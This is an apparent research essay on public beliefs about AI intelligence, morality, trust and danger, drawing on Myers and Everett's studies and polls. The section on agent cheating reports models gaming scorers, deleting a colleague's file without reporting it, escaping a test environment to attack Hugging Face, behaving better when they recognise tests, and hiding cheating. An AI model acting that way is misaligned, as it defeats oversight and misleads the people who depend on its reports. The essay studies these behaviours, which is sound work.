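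*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier study of 52 models, found a weaker relation, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance from people among models whose developers publish their size. Newer versions were not consistently closer to people. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had a distance of 0.8, and its successor, Llama 3.1, had a distance of 1.6. OpenAI's GPT-4 came as close as 0.6, while most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models were between 0.9 and 1.0.

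Myers and Everett cite both studies as evidence that more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better. But size is only a rough guide to capability, and a model that matches people better is not necessarily more moral. The Moral Machine's participants preferred to save people who were physically fit or had high social status, and Ahmad and Takemoto put these preferences at about 0.2 for fitness and 0.3 for status. A model that ignored both factors and otherwise agreed with people exactly would be √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36, away from human preferences. That is more than half the distance of the closest model they tested, even though many people would think it better not to rank lives by status.

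A model also has nothing at stake when it answers these dilemmas. Its answers show what it has learned about human preferences, which is a form of moral competence. To find evidence of anything like moral motivation, researchers have to look at what systems do when bad behaviour would help them finish a task.

### How often AI agents cheat

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can often finish a task by cheating. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, began publishing its results in December 2026. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, it gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating included fooling the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up storage space.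 It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page and Faisal's article.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
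| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Models of similar capability cheated at very different rates. The models that cheated least are among the most capable available, which seems to fit the benevolence expectation. But GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon are all leading models released in November 2026, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Grok 4.7 cheated about 60 times as often. It may be less capable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and differences in training are a more plausible cause.

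Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5, which could lead someone who followed only those models to conclude that greater intelligence had made them more honest. But developers change their training methods between versions as well as making the models more capable, and either could explain the improvement. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, so small differences near the top of the ranking are uninformative. He adds that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

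The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, checked whether more capable models cheat more or less. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of their runs, with 475 runs per model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. AISI concludes that training has a substantial effect on cheating, though it compared finished models and did not vary their training.

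In AISI's tests, some models generated reasoning about whether an action would be cheating, and then took that action. This resembles a fraudster who understands a norm but does not care about it. However, AISI does not infer an intention to deceive, and the models often described their actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

A more capable model can do more harm even if it cheats at the same rate as a weaker one, and it may be harder to catch. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A much weaker system could not have done this, even if it were just as prone to cheating.

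More capable models may also be better at recognising tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), tested two versions of Claude Fable on a task on which they often cheated. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour. This line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The newer model therefore appeared 46 percentage points better with the line and 23 points better without it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, tests that models can recognise will exaggerate how much their behaviour improves as they become more capable.

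### Where good behaviour comes from

Myers and Everett attribute the link between capability and good behaviour largely to deliberate safety work. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Developers also train models to follow written principles and hire testers to provoke bad behaviour so they can correct it. Myers and Everett write that a highly capable model without such training, or with its effects removed, does not show the same alignment, but cite no experiment to support this.

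One of Takemoto's results fits this explanation poorly. If better safety methods had caused the closer match with human judgements, newer models should have done better than older ones of the same size. Takemoto used release date as a rough measure of progress in safety methods and found that it did not improve the prediction once size was taken into account. Takemoto suggests that models learn about human values from their training text. Larger models may learn more from that text, in which case part of the closer match comes from human writing, and neither safety work nor intelligence alone explains it.

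But this is weak evidence that the link would hold without safety training. About 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so methods had little time to improve. Takemoto also preferred models that developers had trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, because models without this training often answer unreliably. Developers may also have trained their larger models more carefully.

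Training can also make behaviour worse. Developers often reward an agent for results, so a shortcut that produces the right result earns the same reward as honest work. Faisal mentions August 2026 research from Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Training that makes a system more capable can make it less trustworthy, unless developers notice the cheating and stop rewarding it.

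Safety training also seems to work less well on hard tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with opportunities to take shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman interprets this as evidence that training suppresses cheating only when the model can still find an honest solution. More capable models can solve more tasks honestly, but people will also give them harder ones, so it is unclear whether cheating will become rarer overall. Thaman also found that simple changes to the environment cut cheating by about 88 per cent without making the models less successful. A model's apparent good character may therefore depend partly on how few chances it has to misbehave.

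### How the belief could undermine itself

If safety work produces much of the good behaviour people see, they could be roughly right to expect smarter systems to behave better, but for the wrong reason. Myers and Everett argue that people who credit intelligence for a system's good behaviour may see little need for separate safety work. The public may then demand less of it, and policymakers may require less. Companies under pressure from competitors could cut back, and the next generation of systems would be more capable but behave worse. Myers and Everett call this a "self-undermining prophecy", because the belief is accurate only as long as people continue the safety work it discourages. Vaccination has a similar problem when a disease becomes so rare that parents no longer see a reason to vaccinate their children against it.

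The argument is plausible, but Myers and Everett did not test its main step, because they asked no questions about policy. Someone who expects a smarter AI to be more moral may still want developers to check that it is. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep checking, since few customers will pay for an agent that deletes their colleagues' files. If behaviour did get worse, published test results and public incidents could correct the belief before it did much damage.

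How well this correction works depends on whether people notice the bad behaviour. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and said it was wrong less than half the time. If more capable systems are also better at hiding bad behaviour, users may keep believing that the systems' behaviour is improving after it has stopped improving. The risk is greatest where nobody tests a system independently, or where a developer releases a model without safety training that anyone can download and run.

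### Whether the inference is an error

Someone who has used several generations of chatbots could defend the benevolence expectation as a rule of thumb. If they have seen newer systems give more considerate answers, they can expect the same of the next one, even without a theory of machine morality.

Myers and Everett accept that this reply has some force for moral competence, because more capable systems are better at identifying and applying moral norms, but they think it has less force for motivation. Their participants expected a smarter AI to care more about people, whereas RLHF trains a system to act in ways that people prefer and may not make it care about anyone. A defender can answer that a system that reliably acts as if it cares is just as useful, because users mainly need to predict what it will do. But motives matter for predicting behaviour in untested situations. A system that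 behaves well only when it recognises a test would seem reliable during testing and then behave badly once people depended on it.

The rule of thumb is also less accurate than its defenders think. It works fairly well for answers to moral dilemmas, but AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating. Anyone choosing an agent in December 2026 would learn more about its honesty from Gray Swan's figures than from its intelligence test scores.

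It is harder to say whether the participants themselves made a mistake. When developers improve a product's safety along with its intelligence, experience with that product is a poor guide to a breakthrough that affects intelligence alone. But participants may have trusted OmegaAI's developers to continue their safety work.

A further experiment could distinguish these possibilities by telling all participants about the same gain in OmegaAI's intelligence and telling half of them that its developers had removed its safety training. People in that half who were relying on experience with ordinary products should stop expecting OmegaAI to become more moral. If that half's morality ratings rose as much as the other half's, they would seem to believe that intelligence itself makes a machine good. Asking both groups how much developers should spend on safety, before and after they read about the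 gain, would test whether this belief reduces demand for safety work.

Testing whether greater intelligence makes AI systems behave better would require an experiment on the systems themselves. A developer could train models of several sizes with and without safety training, keep everything else the same, and measure how often they cheated in situations they did not identify as tests. If the larger models cheated less even without safety training, people who expect intelligence to improve behaviour would be right that larger models behave better and that intelligence is the cause, at least for models trained on human writing.

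## Why added intelligence raises both trust and fear

In all nine studies, Myers and Everett also asked how trustworthy and how dangerous the AI was. Participants usually trusted a more intelligent AI more, and in three studies they both trusted it more and thought it more dangerous. The two reactions are compatible. A parent may trust a 17-year-old more than a seven-year-old and still worry more about the damage the older child could do with a car.

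### Two routes from intelligence to danger

Greater intelligence increases an AI's capacity for harm, but people also expect a smarter AI to have better motives, which makes it seem less likely to want to harm anyone. Myers and Everett suggest that these opposing forces may explain why intelligence raised danger ratings in some studies and not in others. They do not write their account as an equation, but a simple version is:

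ΔD = (c × ΔI) + (b × ΔM)

Here ΔD, ΔI and ΔM are the changes in how dangerous, how intelligent and how moral the AI seems, where morality includes how good its motives seem. The effect of one extra point of intelligence on perceived danger is c, which should be positive when morality stays the same. The effect of one extra point of morality is b, which should be negative when intelligence stays the same.

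The change in morality depends partly on the change in intelligence. If each extra point of intelligence adds m points of morality, then ΔM = m × ΔI, and the equation becomes:

ΔD = (c + b × m) × ΔI

A smarter AI seems more dangerous if people think its greater capacity for harm outweighs its better motives, and less dangerous if they think the opposite. If the two effects cancel out, people rate the AI as equally dangerous, even though they now see it as both more capable of harm and better motivated.

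Both routes should raise trust, because people have reason to rely on a system that makes fewer mistakes and on one that means well. Trust should therefore rise more consistently than danger.

### Results of the nine studies

The table gives the average ratings in Myers and Everett on scales from 1 to 7. In each pair, the first number is for the less intelligent version and the second is for the more intelligent one. The Study 3 figures are instead estimated changes on the slider, which runs from −50 to 50. The pilots did not include Tom.

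| Study | Trust in AI | Danger from AI | Trust in Tom | Danger from Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 3.26, 3.80 | 4.05, 5.08 | – | – |
| Pilot B | 3.10, 4.63 | 4.39, 4.07 | – | – |
| Pilot C | 3.82, 3.64 | 4.06, 4.89 | – | – |
| Pilot D | 2.96, 3.37 | 3.92, 4.81 | – | – |
| Study 1a | 2.70, 4.29 | 4.38, 4.39 | 4.14, 4.81 | 3.18, 3.40 |
| Study 1b | 2.49, 4.29 | 4.49, 4.51 | 3.99, 4.23 | 3.34, 3.98 |
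| Study 2a | 2.51, 4.48 | 4.60, 4.49 | 4.04, 4.61 | 3.65, 4.10 |
| Study 2b | 2.48, 4.52 | 4.68, 4.31 | 4.29, 4.48 | 3.33, 3.87 |
| Study 3 (change) | +18.05 | +12.80 | +3.55 | +4.23 |

Trust in the AI rose in every study except Pilot C. Perceived danger rose clearly in Pilots A, C and D and in Study 3, and hardly changed in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a. It fell a little in Pilot B and Study 2b, but the evidence for both falls is weak. Myers and Everett calculated a Bayes factor for each comparison, which measures how much more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none. The Bayes factors for these two falls were 1.0 and 0.98, and a value of 1 means the data are equally likely either way. In Study 1b, the data were about 12 times as likely if there was no difference in perceived danger.

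Two general statements in Myers and Everett's discussion do not match these results. They write that higher intelligence increased trust across all the studies, but trust in the AI fell by 0.18 points in Pilot C, though the evidence for that fall is weak. They also write that higher intelligence reduced fear of humans but not of AI. But participants in Studies 1b, 2a, 2b and 3 thought the more intelligent Tom was more dangerous, and the small rise in Study 1a could easily be chance.

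### Why the starting point matters

Trust rose most, by 1.5 to 2.0 points, in Pilot B and Studies 1a to 2b, where the less intelligent AI was close to useless. It rose by about half a point in Pilot A and 0.4 in Pilot D, and it did not rise in Pilot C, which began with a system comparable to ChatGPT. Much of the effect may therefore come from people distrusting an incompetent machine. Someone who already uses a capable chatbot has less reason to trust it more when it improves.

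Incompetence can also make a machine seem dangerous. Participants in the main studies rated the very unintelligent OmegaAI between 4.38 and 4.68 for danger, higher than the 4.06 that participants in Pilot C gave the ChatGPT-like system. The first group may have imagined a stupid AI misreading a scan or misdirecting an ambulance. Making such a system smarter would prevent some accidents but also make it more capable of deliberate harm, so the net effect on danger would be small. A competent system already causes fewer accidents, so more intelligence mostly makes it more capable of deliberate harm.

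This explanation fits most of the table, but the studies also differed in other ways. In the pilots, Myers and Everett asked whether the AI would "present a danger to us", which may bring to mind a threat to humanity. In the main studies, they asked only whether it would be dangerous. Participants in Pilot D also read that OmegaAI had become a real autonomous agent, and its autonomy may have worried them more than its intelligence did.

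In Pilot C, which is closest to the systems people already use, perceived danger rose but trust did not. However, participants took part in 2023, when ChatGPT was much weaker than it is in December 2026, according to the data record *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* (Everett, 2026).

### Estimating the two routes

Ratings from participants who read about a gain in morality let us estimate c and b, because they show how danger changes when morality changes a lot and intelligence only a little.

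In Study 1b, the rise in OmegaAI's intelligence added 3.42 points to its intelligence rating, 1.11 to its morality rating and 0.02 to its danger rating. For a separate group, the rise in its morality added 0.99 points to its intelligence rating and 3.61 to its morality rating, and took 1.28 off its danger rating. This gives two equations:

3.42c + 1.11b = 0.02

0.99c + 3.61b = −1.28

The solution is c ≈ 0.133 and b ≈ −0.391. For participants who read about greater intelligence, added ability would then have raised the danger rating by 0.133 × 3.42, or about 0.45 points, and better motives would have lowered it by 0.391 × 1.11, or about 0.43 points. These effects nearly cancel, which would explain why the rating barely moved.

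The same calculation gives a very different result for Pilot C. The increase in intelligence raised the AI's intelligence rating by 0.95 points, its morality rating by 0.24 and its danger rating by 0.83. The increase in morality added 0.12 to intelligence, 1.90 to morality and 0.02 to danger. This makes c about 0.89 and b about −0.05, so almost all of the change in danger comes from ability. The estimate of c is probably too high, because the intelligence scale left little room for a larger rise. The estimate of b is harder to dismiss. Participants had read that the AI was now astoundingly better at caring about human welfare and avoiding harm, and they rated it far more moral, yet they thought it just as dangerous as before. Pilot D produced much the same result.

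One possible reason is that people do not think the danger from an ordinary chatbot comes from its morals. If they are worried about losing their jobs, or about criminals using the system, a kinder chatbot would do little to reassure them. The AI in Study 1b began with very low morality and a danger rating of 5.39, so participants had an obvious reason to feel safer once its morality improved. Good motives may reduce fear mainly when people previously suspected the AI of having bad ones.

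These estimates illustrate the account but do not test it, because two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution. They also rely on each extra point having the same effect whatever an AI's starting level, but the difference between Study 1b and Pilot C suggests that it does not.

### Knowing about morality and caring about it

In Study 3, Myers and Everett tested how well the changes people expected in moral competence and moral motivation predicted the changes they expected in trust and danger. For each extra point of expected change in motivation, the expected change in trust was 0.66 points higher and the expected change in danger was 0.36 points lower. For each extra point of expected change in competence, the expected change in trust was 0.22 points lower, but there was no reliable difference in the expected change in danger.

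Suppose Ann and Ben both expect the breakthrough to raise OmegaAI's moral competence by 20 points, but Ann expects its motivation to rise by 5 points and Ben expects a rise of 25. The model predicts that Ben's estimate of the change in trust will be 13.2 points higher than Ann's (0.66 × 20) and that his estimate of the change in danger will be 7.2 points lower (0.36 × 20). Carla agrees with Ann about motivation but expects competence to rise by 40 points, so her predicted change in trust is 4.4 points lower than Ann's (0.22 × 20).

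Carla trusts OmegaAI less because she thinks it will understand morality better. Yet when Myers and Everett looked at competence without accounting for motivation, people who expected a larger gain in competence also expected a larger gain in OmegaAI's trustworthiness. They suggest that people usually expect competence and motivation to rise together, and that an AI that learns more about morality without caring more about it seems less trustworthy. Such an AI would be better at working out what people want to hear.

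But the negative figure for competence was only narrowly reliable by the usual statistical test. When two predictors overlap as much as these do, small quirks in the data can turn a weak relation negative. The relation between motivation and danger is fragile too, because it became statistically reliable only after Myers and Everett added competence to the model. The link between motivation and trust is much firmer. All these figures come from a model covering both Tom and OmegaAI, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two.

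Expecting better motives may not cause people to trust an AI, even though the two are firmly linked. Everyone who judged OmegaAI in Study 3 read about the same breakthrough, so differences in expected motivation came from the participants themselves. An optimist might answer every question favourably, and someone who already trusted AI might decide for that reason that it must have good motives. To establish the cause, researchers would have to vary what participants are told about motivation, for example by telling only some of them that tests had found no change in how much OmegaAI cared about people.

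The averages also don't show whether the same people expected both more trust and more danger. Estimates for OmegaAI varied widely, with standard deviations of 23.03 for trust and 27.69 for danger. Both averages could be positive even if some participants expected a trustworthy and safe machine while others expected an untrustworthy and dangerous one.

### Capable robots and clever villains

Psychologists were studying fear of capable machines well before ChatGPT. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 Americans one of four short documentary-style films. Two of the films included an interview with Geminoid HI-2, a robot that has hair, skin and clothes and closely resembles the engineer who made it. The other two included an interview with NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously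 a machine. Some participants heard that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at tasks such as weightlifting and chess, while others heard only that the robots could do these tasks.

Participants then rated how far robots in general threatened human jobs, resources and safety. Among those who saw Geminoid, the claim that robots could outperform humans raised the rating from 4.33 to 4.88 on a 7-point scale. Among those who saw NAO, the rating was 4.49 without the claim and 4.25 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The claim also lowered support for robotics research among those who saw Geminoid, from 5.94 to 5.12 on a 10-point scale, but not among those who saw NAO.

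In this experiment, superior ability alone did not make robots more threatening. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may assume a less humanlike robot remains under human control. Myers and Everett cite the experiment as part of a literature in which greater competence by itself makes machines more threatening, but the result is weaker than that.

A later experiment, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), tested control more directly. Americans watched a video of robots doing various tasks. Some learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those who saw the autonomous robots considered robots in general more threatening and were more opposed to robotics research. This supports the suspicion that autonomy contributed to the rise in perceived danger in Pilot D. It also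 suggests that ability alone isn't enough for the first route, since people may be comfortable with a powerful machine as long as they think somebody can stop it.

Research on how people judge each other suggests that the two routes may also interact. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When It's Bad to Be Friendly and Smart*, found that people value competence in someone only if that person is moral. In one of their experiments, according to Chicago Booth's *Morality*, participants imagined moral or immoral acquaintances and preferred the moral ones to be competent and the immoral ones not to be. Competence makes an immoral person worse because it makes them more likely to succeed in doing harm.

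If people reason about AI in the same way, danger is closer to capacity multiplied by the will to harm than to the sum in the equation above. Suppose an AI scores 2 for capacity and 3 for ill will, so its danger is 6. If its capacity doubles to 4, the danger falls to 4 if its ill will drops to 1, but rises to 8 if its ill will drops only to 2. Extra intelligence would frighten people most when they already doubted the machine's motives. Myers and Everett could not check this because they varied intelligence and morality in separate groups. They recommend a study that varies both at once, which would show whether intelligence adds more danger to an immoral AI than to a moral one.

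### What people mean by trust

The trust ratings are ambiguous, because someone who calls OmegaAI trustworthy may mean that it gives correct answers or that it has good intentions. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) calls the first performance trust and the second moral trust. A smarter AI can earn performance trust even from someone who thinks it has no motives. Part of the rise in trust in the table may therefore not come from a belief that intelligence makes a machine good.

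The balance between the two kinds of trust depends on the system. In a 2026 study of 20 AI systems, Claessens and Everett found that people's overall trust was related to both performance and morality. Everett and colleagues report that performance was the stronger indicator for systems such as Google Maps, and morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones. A driver mostly needs a map to be accurate, but a drone's accuracy reassures only people who approve of how it chooses its targets and gives others a reason to fear it.

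Participants in the Myers and Everett studies knew little about what OmegaAI would be used for, except in Pilot B, where its task was vaccine research. Pilot B is the only pilot in which perceived danger did not rise. In the other studies, participants had to imagine a use, and those who pictured a navigation app probably answered differently from those who pictured a weapon.

### Measuring trust and fear separately

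Some questionnaires treat fear as the opposite of trust. Myers and Everett give the example of the Trust in Automation Scale, which dates from 2000. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, by McGrath, Lack and colleagues, describes the scale as commonly used. It includes the statement "I can trust the system" and another saying that the system's action will have a harmful outcome. Agreeing with the second statement lowers a person's total score for trust.

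Applying this method to Pilot A shows what it can hide. On a 7-point scale, reversing a danger rating means subtracting it from 8. The average of trust and reversed danger is then:

Pessimistic account: (3.26 + 3.95) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.61

Optimistic account: (3.80 + 2.92) ÷ 2 = 3.36

Trust was 0.54 points higher and perceived danger 1.03 points higher among people who read the optimistic account. A researcher who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that news of rapid progress made people slightly less trusting.

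Asking about fear and trust separately can also show where fear matters, which a single score running from fear to trust cannot. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Angrisani, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,491 Americans trusted advances in AI less than other scientific advances. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships. Fear was the most important factor behind the gap in linguistics, but the gap had different explanations in other subjects.

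The same problem affects comparisons between individuals. Someone who rates an AI 6 for both trust and danger gets the same combined score, 4, as someone who rates it 2 for both. The first person thinks the AI is reliable but could do great harm, while the second would not rely on it but sees little to fear.

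## Why many people expect a superintelligent AI to turn against humans

In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain how a superintelligence, an AI more intellectually capable than the smartest humans, would treat people. Forty-two per cent expected it to treat people poorly, 15 per cent expected it to treat them well, and the remaining 43 per cent chose neither answer.

The result can be reconciled with Myers and Everett's finding that British participants expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral, because an AI's morals could improve and still be poor. Someone who thinks today's chatbots have no conscience may expect a superintelligence to have a weak one, and would still not want it to have power over them.

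### Expecting harm and worrying about it

YouGov's question is useful because it asks what people expect, while polls more often ask whether people are worried. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,287 adults in the United Kingdom, 75 per cent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Both majorities probably include people who think the outcome is unlikely but too serious to ignore.

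Survey questions about the likelihood of AI causing human extinction produce very different figures depending on their format. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by a research group called the Sentience Institute, tracks American attitudes to AI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 48 per cent of AIMS respondents in 2023 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. But when YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, only 16 per cent chose robots or AI, while 55 per cent chose nuclear war.

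Some people may believe that AI could well end humanity but that three other things are likelier to do it first. People also tend to agree with survey statements, which would inflate the higher figure. Neither figure measures exactly how many people expect an AI to turn against humans, because an AI could also cause extinction by accident or on somebody's orders.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which of two dangers concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The first answer fits the view that AI is a tool, and the second is closer to the expectation that AI will rebel. But the question forced a choice, and many people hold both fears. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

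### Low morals and great power

Pilot C in Myers and Everett is the best comparison with YouGov's 2023 result, because it took place in Britain in the same year and ended with a superintelligent system. Participants expected the breakthrough to make the system slightly more moral, but they still rated the superintelligence as less moral than the average person. Because it would also have far more power, that small improvement would probably reassure few people.

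In a spring 2026 survey of 1,099 adult US citizens, YouGov (2026) found that 64 per cent had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions, while 23 per cent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount. More people, 47 per cent, trusted it to provide accurate information.

| Ability | AI better than professionals: now, in a decade | AI worse than professionals: now, in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34%, 37% | 24%, 23% |
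| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22%, 31% | 38%, 34% |
| Driving cars | 14%, 22% | 54%, 41% |
| Judging court cases | 10%, 13% | 57%, 52% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10%, 13% | 58%, 56% |

The share of YouGov respondents who thought AI worse than professionals fell by 13 points for driving but only 2 points for ethical decisions, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Many Americans evidently expect AI's practical skills to improve faster than its ethics. An AI that developed this way would become more powerful without becoming much more moral, which is a good reason to expect it to treat people worse. However, YouGov did not ask respondents to imagine a superintelligence, and some may have pictured only a slightly better chatbot.

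YouGov's British survey of December 2023 also found that people were less comfortable with more intelligent AI. For an AI less intelligent than the average person, 47 per cent were comfortable and 38 per cent were uncomfortable. The figures were 37 and 50 per cent for an AI with human-level intelligence, and 26 and 60 per cent for one more intelligent than the average person. Fear of revolt can explain only part of this decline in comfort. In the same survey, 57 per cent thought human-level AI would be bad for workers, and people who expect to lose their jobs to a smarter machine can be uncomfortable with it even if they don't expect it to turn against humans.

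Doubts about the AI's morals cannot explain everything either. In Study 2b, Myers and Everett's participants rated the augmented OmegaAI slightly above the average person in both moral competence and moral motivation. If YouGov's respondents would have given similar ratings, those who expected poor treatment must have been thinking mainly of the AI's power, or of something else about a superintelligence that Myers and Everett's description left out. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to rate a superintelligence's morals and power and then predict how it would treat them.

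The difference in samples may also contribute. Myers and Everett recruited participants through Prolific, while YouGov weighted its sample to represent British adults. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS survey to two US samples in late 2024, one of 1,099 people recruited to match the census and one of 1,510 people from Prolific. The survey measures perceived threat with questions about whether robots and AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. On a 7-point scale, the average was 4.72 in the census-matched sample and 4.47 in the Prolific sample. If British users of Prolific differ from other Britons in the same way, Myers and Everett's studies somewhat understate how dangerous the public thinks AI is. The gap is too small, though, to account by itself for the difference between a hopeful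 public and a fearful one.

### A will of its own and a drive to dominate

The word "rebellion" combines several ideas. A rebellious machine might have a will of its own, resent the people who use it, want to rule them, or be conscious. A machine could have one of these traits without the others. For example, it could have its own goals and want only to be left alone to pursue them, or it could be conscious and content to serve.

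In 2023, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis asked 1,099 Americans to what extent current language models had each of 14 capacities (*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023). They used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together across respondents. Each capacity receives a loading on each group, and a loading near 1 means the capacity is closely tied to that group.

Beliefs that language models seek power (0.86), have their own motivations (0.85) and decide their own goals (0.74) formed one group, while beliefs that they have feelings (0.67) and experience emotions (0.64) formed another. People who thought language models sought power therefore tended to think the models had their own goals, but not necessarily feelings. People seem to associate an AI having its own will with a drive to dominate, and to see resentment, which is a feeling, as more separate.

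The largest group contained being rational (loading 0.85), thinking analytically (0.79), being friendly with humans (0.85), upholding human values (0.73) and maintaining human-safe goals (0.87). Americans who thought a language model reasoned well also tended to think it was friendly and had safe goals. This fits the benevolence expectation, although a halo effect would produce the same pattern. Seeking power had a loading of only −0.11 on this group, so people's views of a model's intelligence and friendliness barely predicted whether they thought it sought power. This may be why someone can hold both the benevolence and rebellion expectations without noticing a conflict.

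Pauketat and colleagues also found that people who attributed more mind to language models saw AI as less threatening. This result depends on how they measured mind, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with a fear of machines that have minds. They averaged all 14 capacities, and nine of these belong mainly to the group that includes reasoning and friendliness. Only three concern power and independent goals. Someone could get a high score by thinking that chatbots are rational, helpful and aware of their situation, which would help explain why people with high scores were less afraid. A separate analysis of the three items about power and goals might show the opposite relation.

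### Resentment

Many people think humans would give an AI reason to resent them. In its December 2023 survey, YouGov also asked Britons how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human being. Half expected people to treat it poorly and 15 per cent expected them to treat it well, even though 53 per cent thought humans had a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat such a system well. In a familiar story that connects these answers with the fear of a superintelligence, humans abuse their machines and the machines take revenge.

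The percentages don't show that people believe this story. Since 50 and 42 add up to less than 100, the people who expected humans to mistreat AI and the people who expected a superintelligence to mistreat humans could be entirely different groups. Even if many people expected both, they might not be thinking of revenge, because anyone who thinks the strong usually treat the weak badly would give the pessimistic answer to both questions.

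In Pauketat and colleagues' 2023 survey, support for keeping AI subservient to humans had no clear relation to how risky or threatening people thought AI was. This is a little more evidence against a widespread fear of a slave revolt, since such a fear might be expected to link the two opinions. But people who fear a revolt could want either to free the machines or to control them more tightly, and these responses would cancel out in the average.

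### Consciousness

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They conducted the survey in May 2024 and defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure or pain. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. Neither group reached a consensus on whether such systems would behave more morally towards humanity.

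The capacity to feel could make an AI either more or less moral. An AI that knows what pain is like might sympathise with people in pain, or it might hold a grudge against people who caused its own. It would also have something to lose, because being switched off or overworked could matter to it. Some respondents may have agreed that such an AI would be dangerous for this last reason, without expecting it to be cruel. Others may have seen consciousness as a sign of an independent will, which they would have feared just as much in a machine that felt nothing.

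The public and the researchers also differed about which jobs require consciousness. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no capability in the survey that a majority of researchers thought required it. This suggests that greater ability could also frighten people by making an AI seem conscious. A researcher who sees an AI give good therapy may conclude only that it is good at therapy, while a member of the public may conclude that it has feelings and is therefore more dangerous. Dreksler and colleagues did not test whether the people who held the first of these two beliefs also held the second.

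Most people do not think that AI is conscious yet, so any fear they have of conscious machines is about the future. In 2024, the public's median estimate of the probability that some AI system already had subjective experience was 5 per cent, rising to 30 per cent by 2034 and 60 per cent by 2100. AI researchers' median estimates were 1, 25 and 70 per cent. In the census-matched AIMS sample from late 2024, 17 per cent believed that sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent did not and 38 per cent were unsure.

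The figures on danger are less precise than the sample sizes suggest. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person a random seven of 14 statements, so about half of each group judged each statement. Of the researchers who received an invitation, 6.2 per cent took part, but they couldn't tell from the email that the survey was about consciousness, which limits the risk that only people with strong views on it replied. The public sample came from Prolific, whose American users perceive less threat from AI than the general population, so the 59 per cent figure may be too low.

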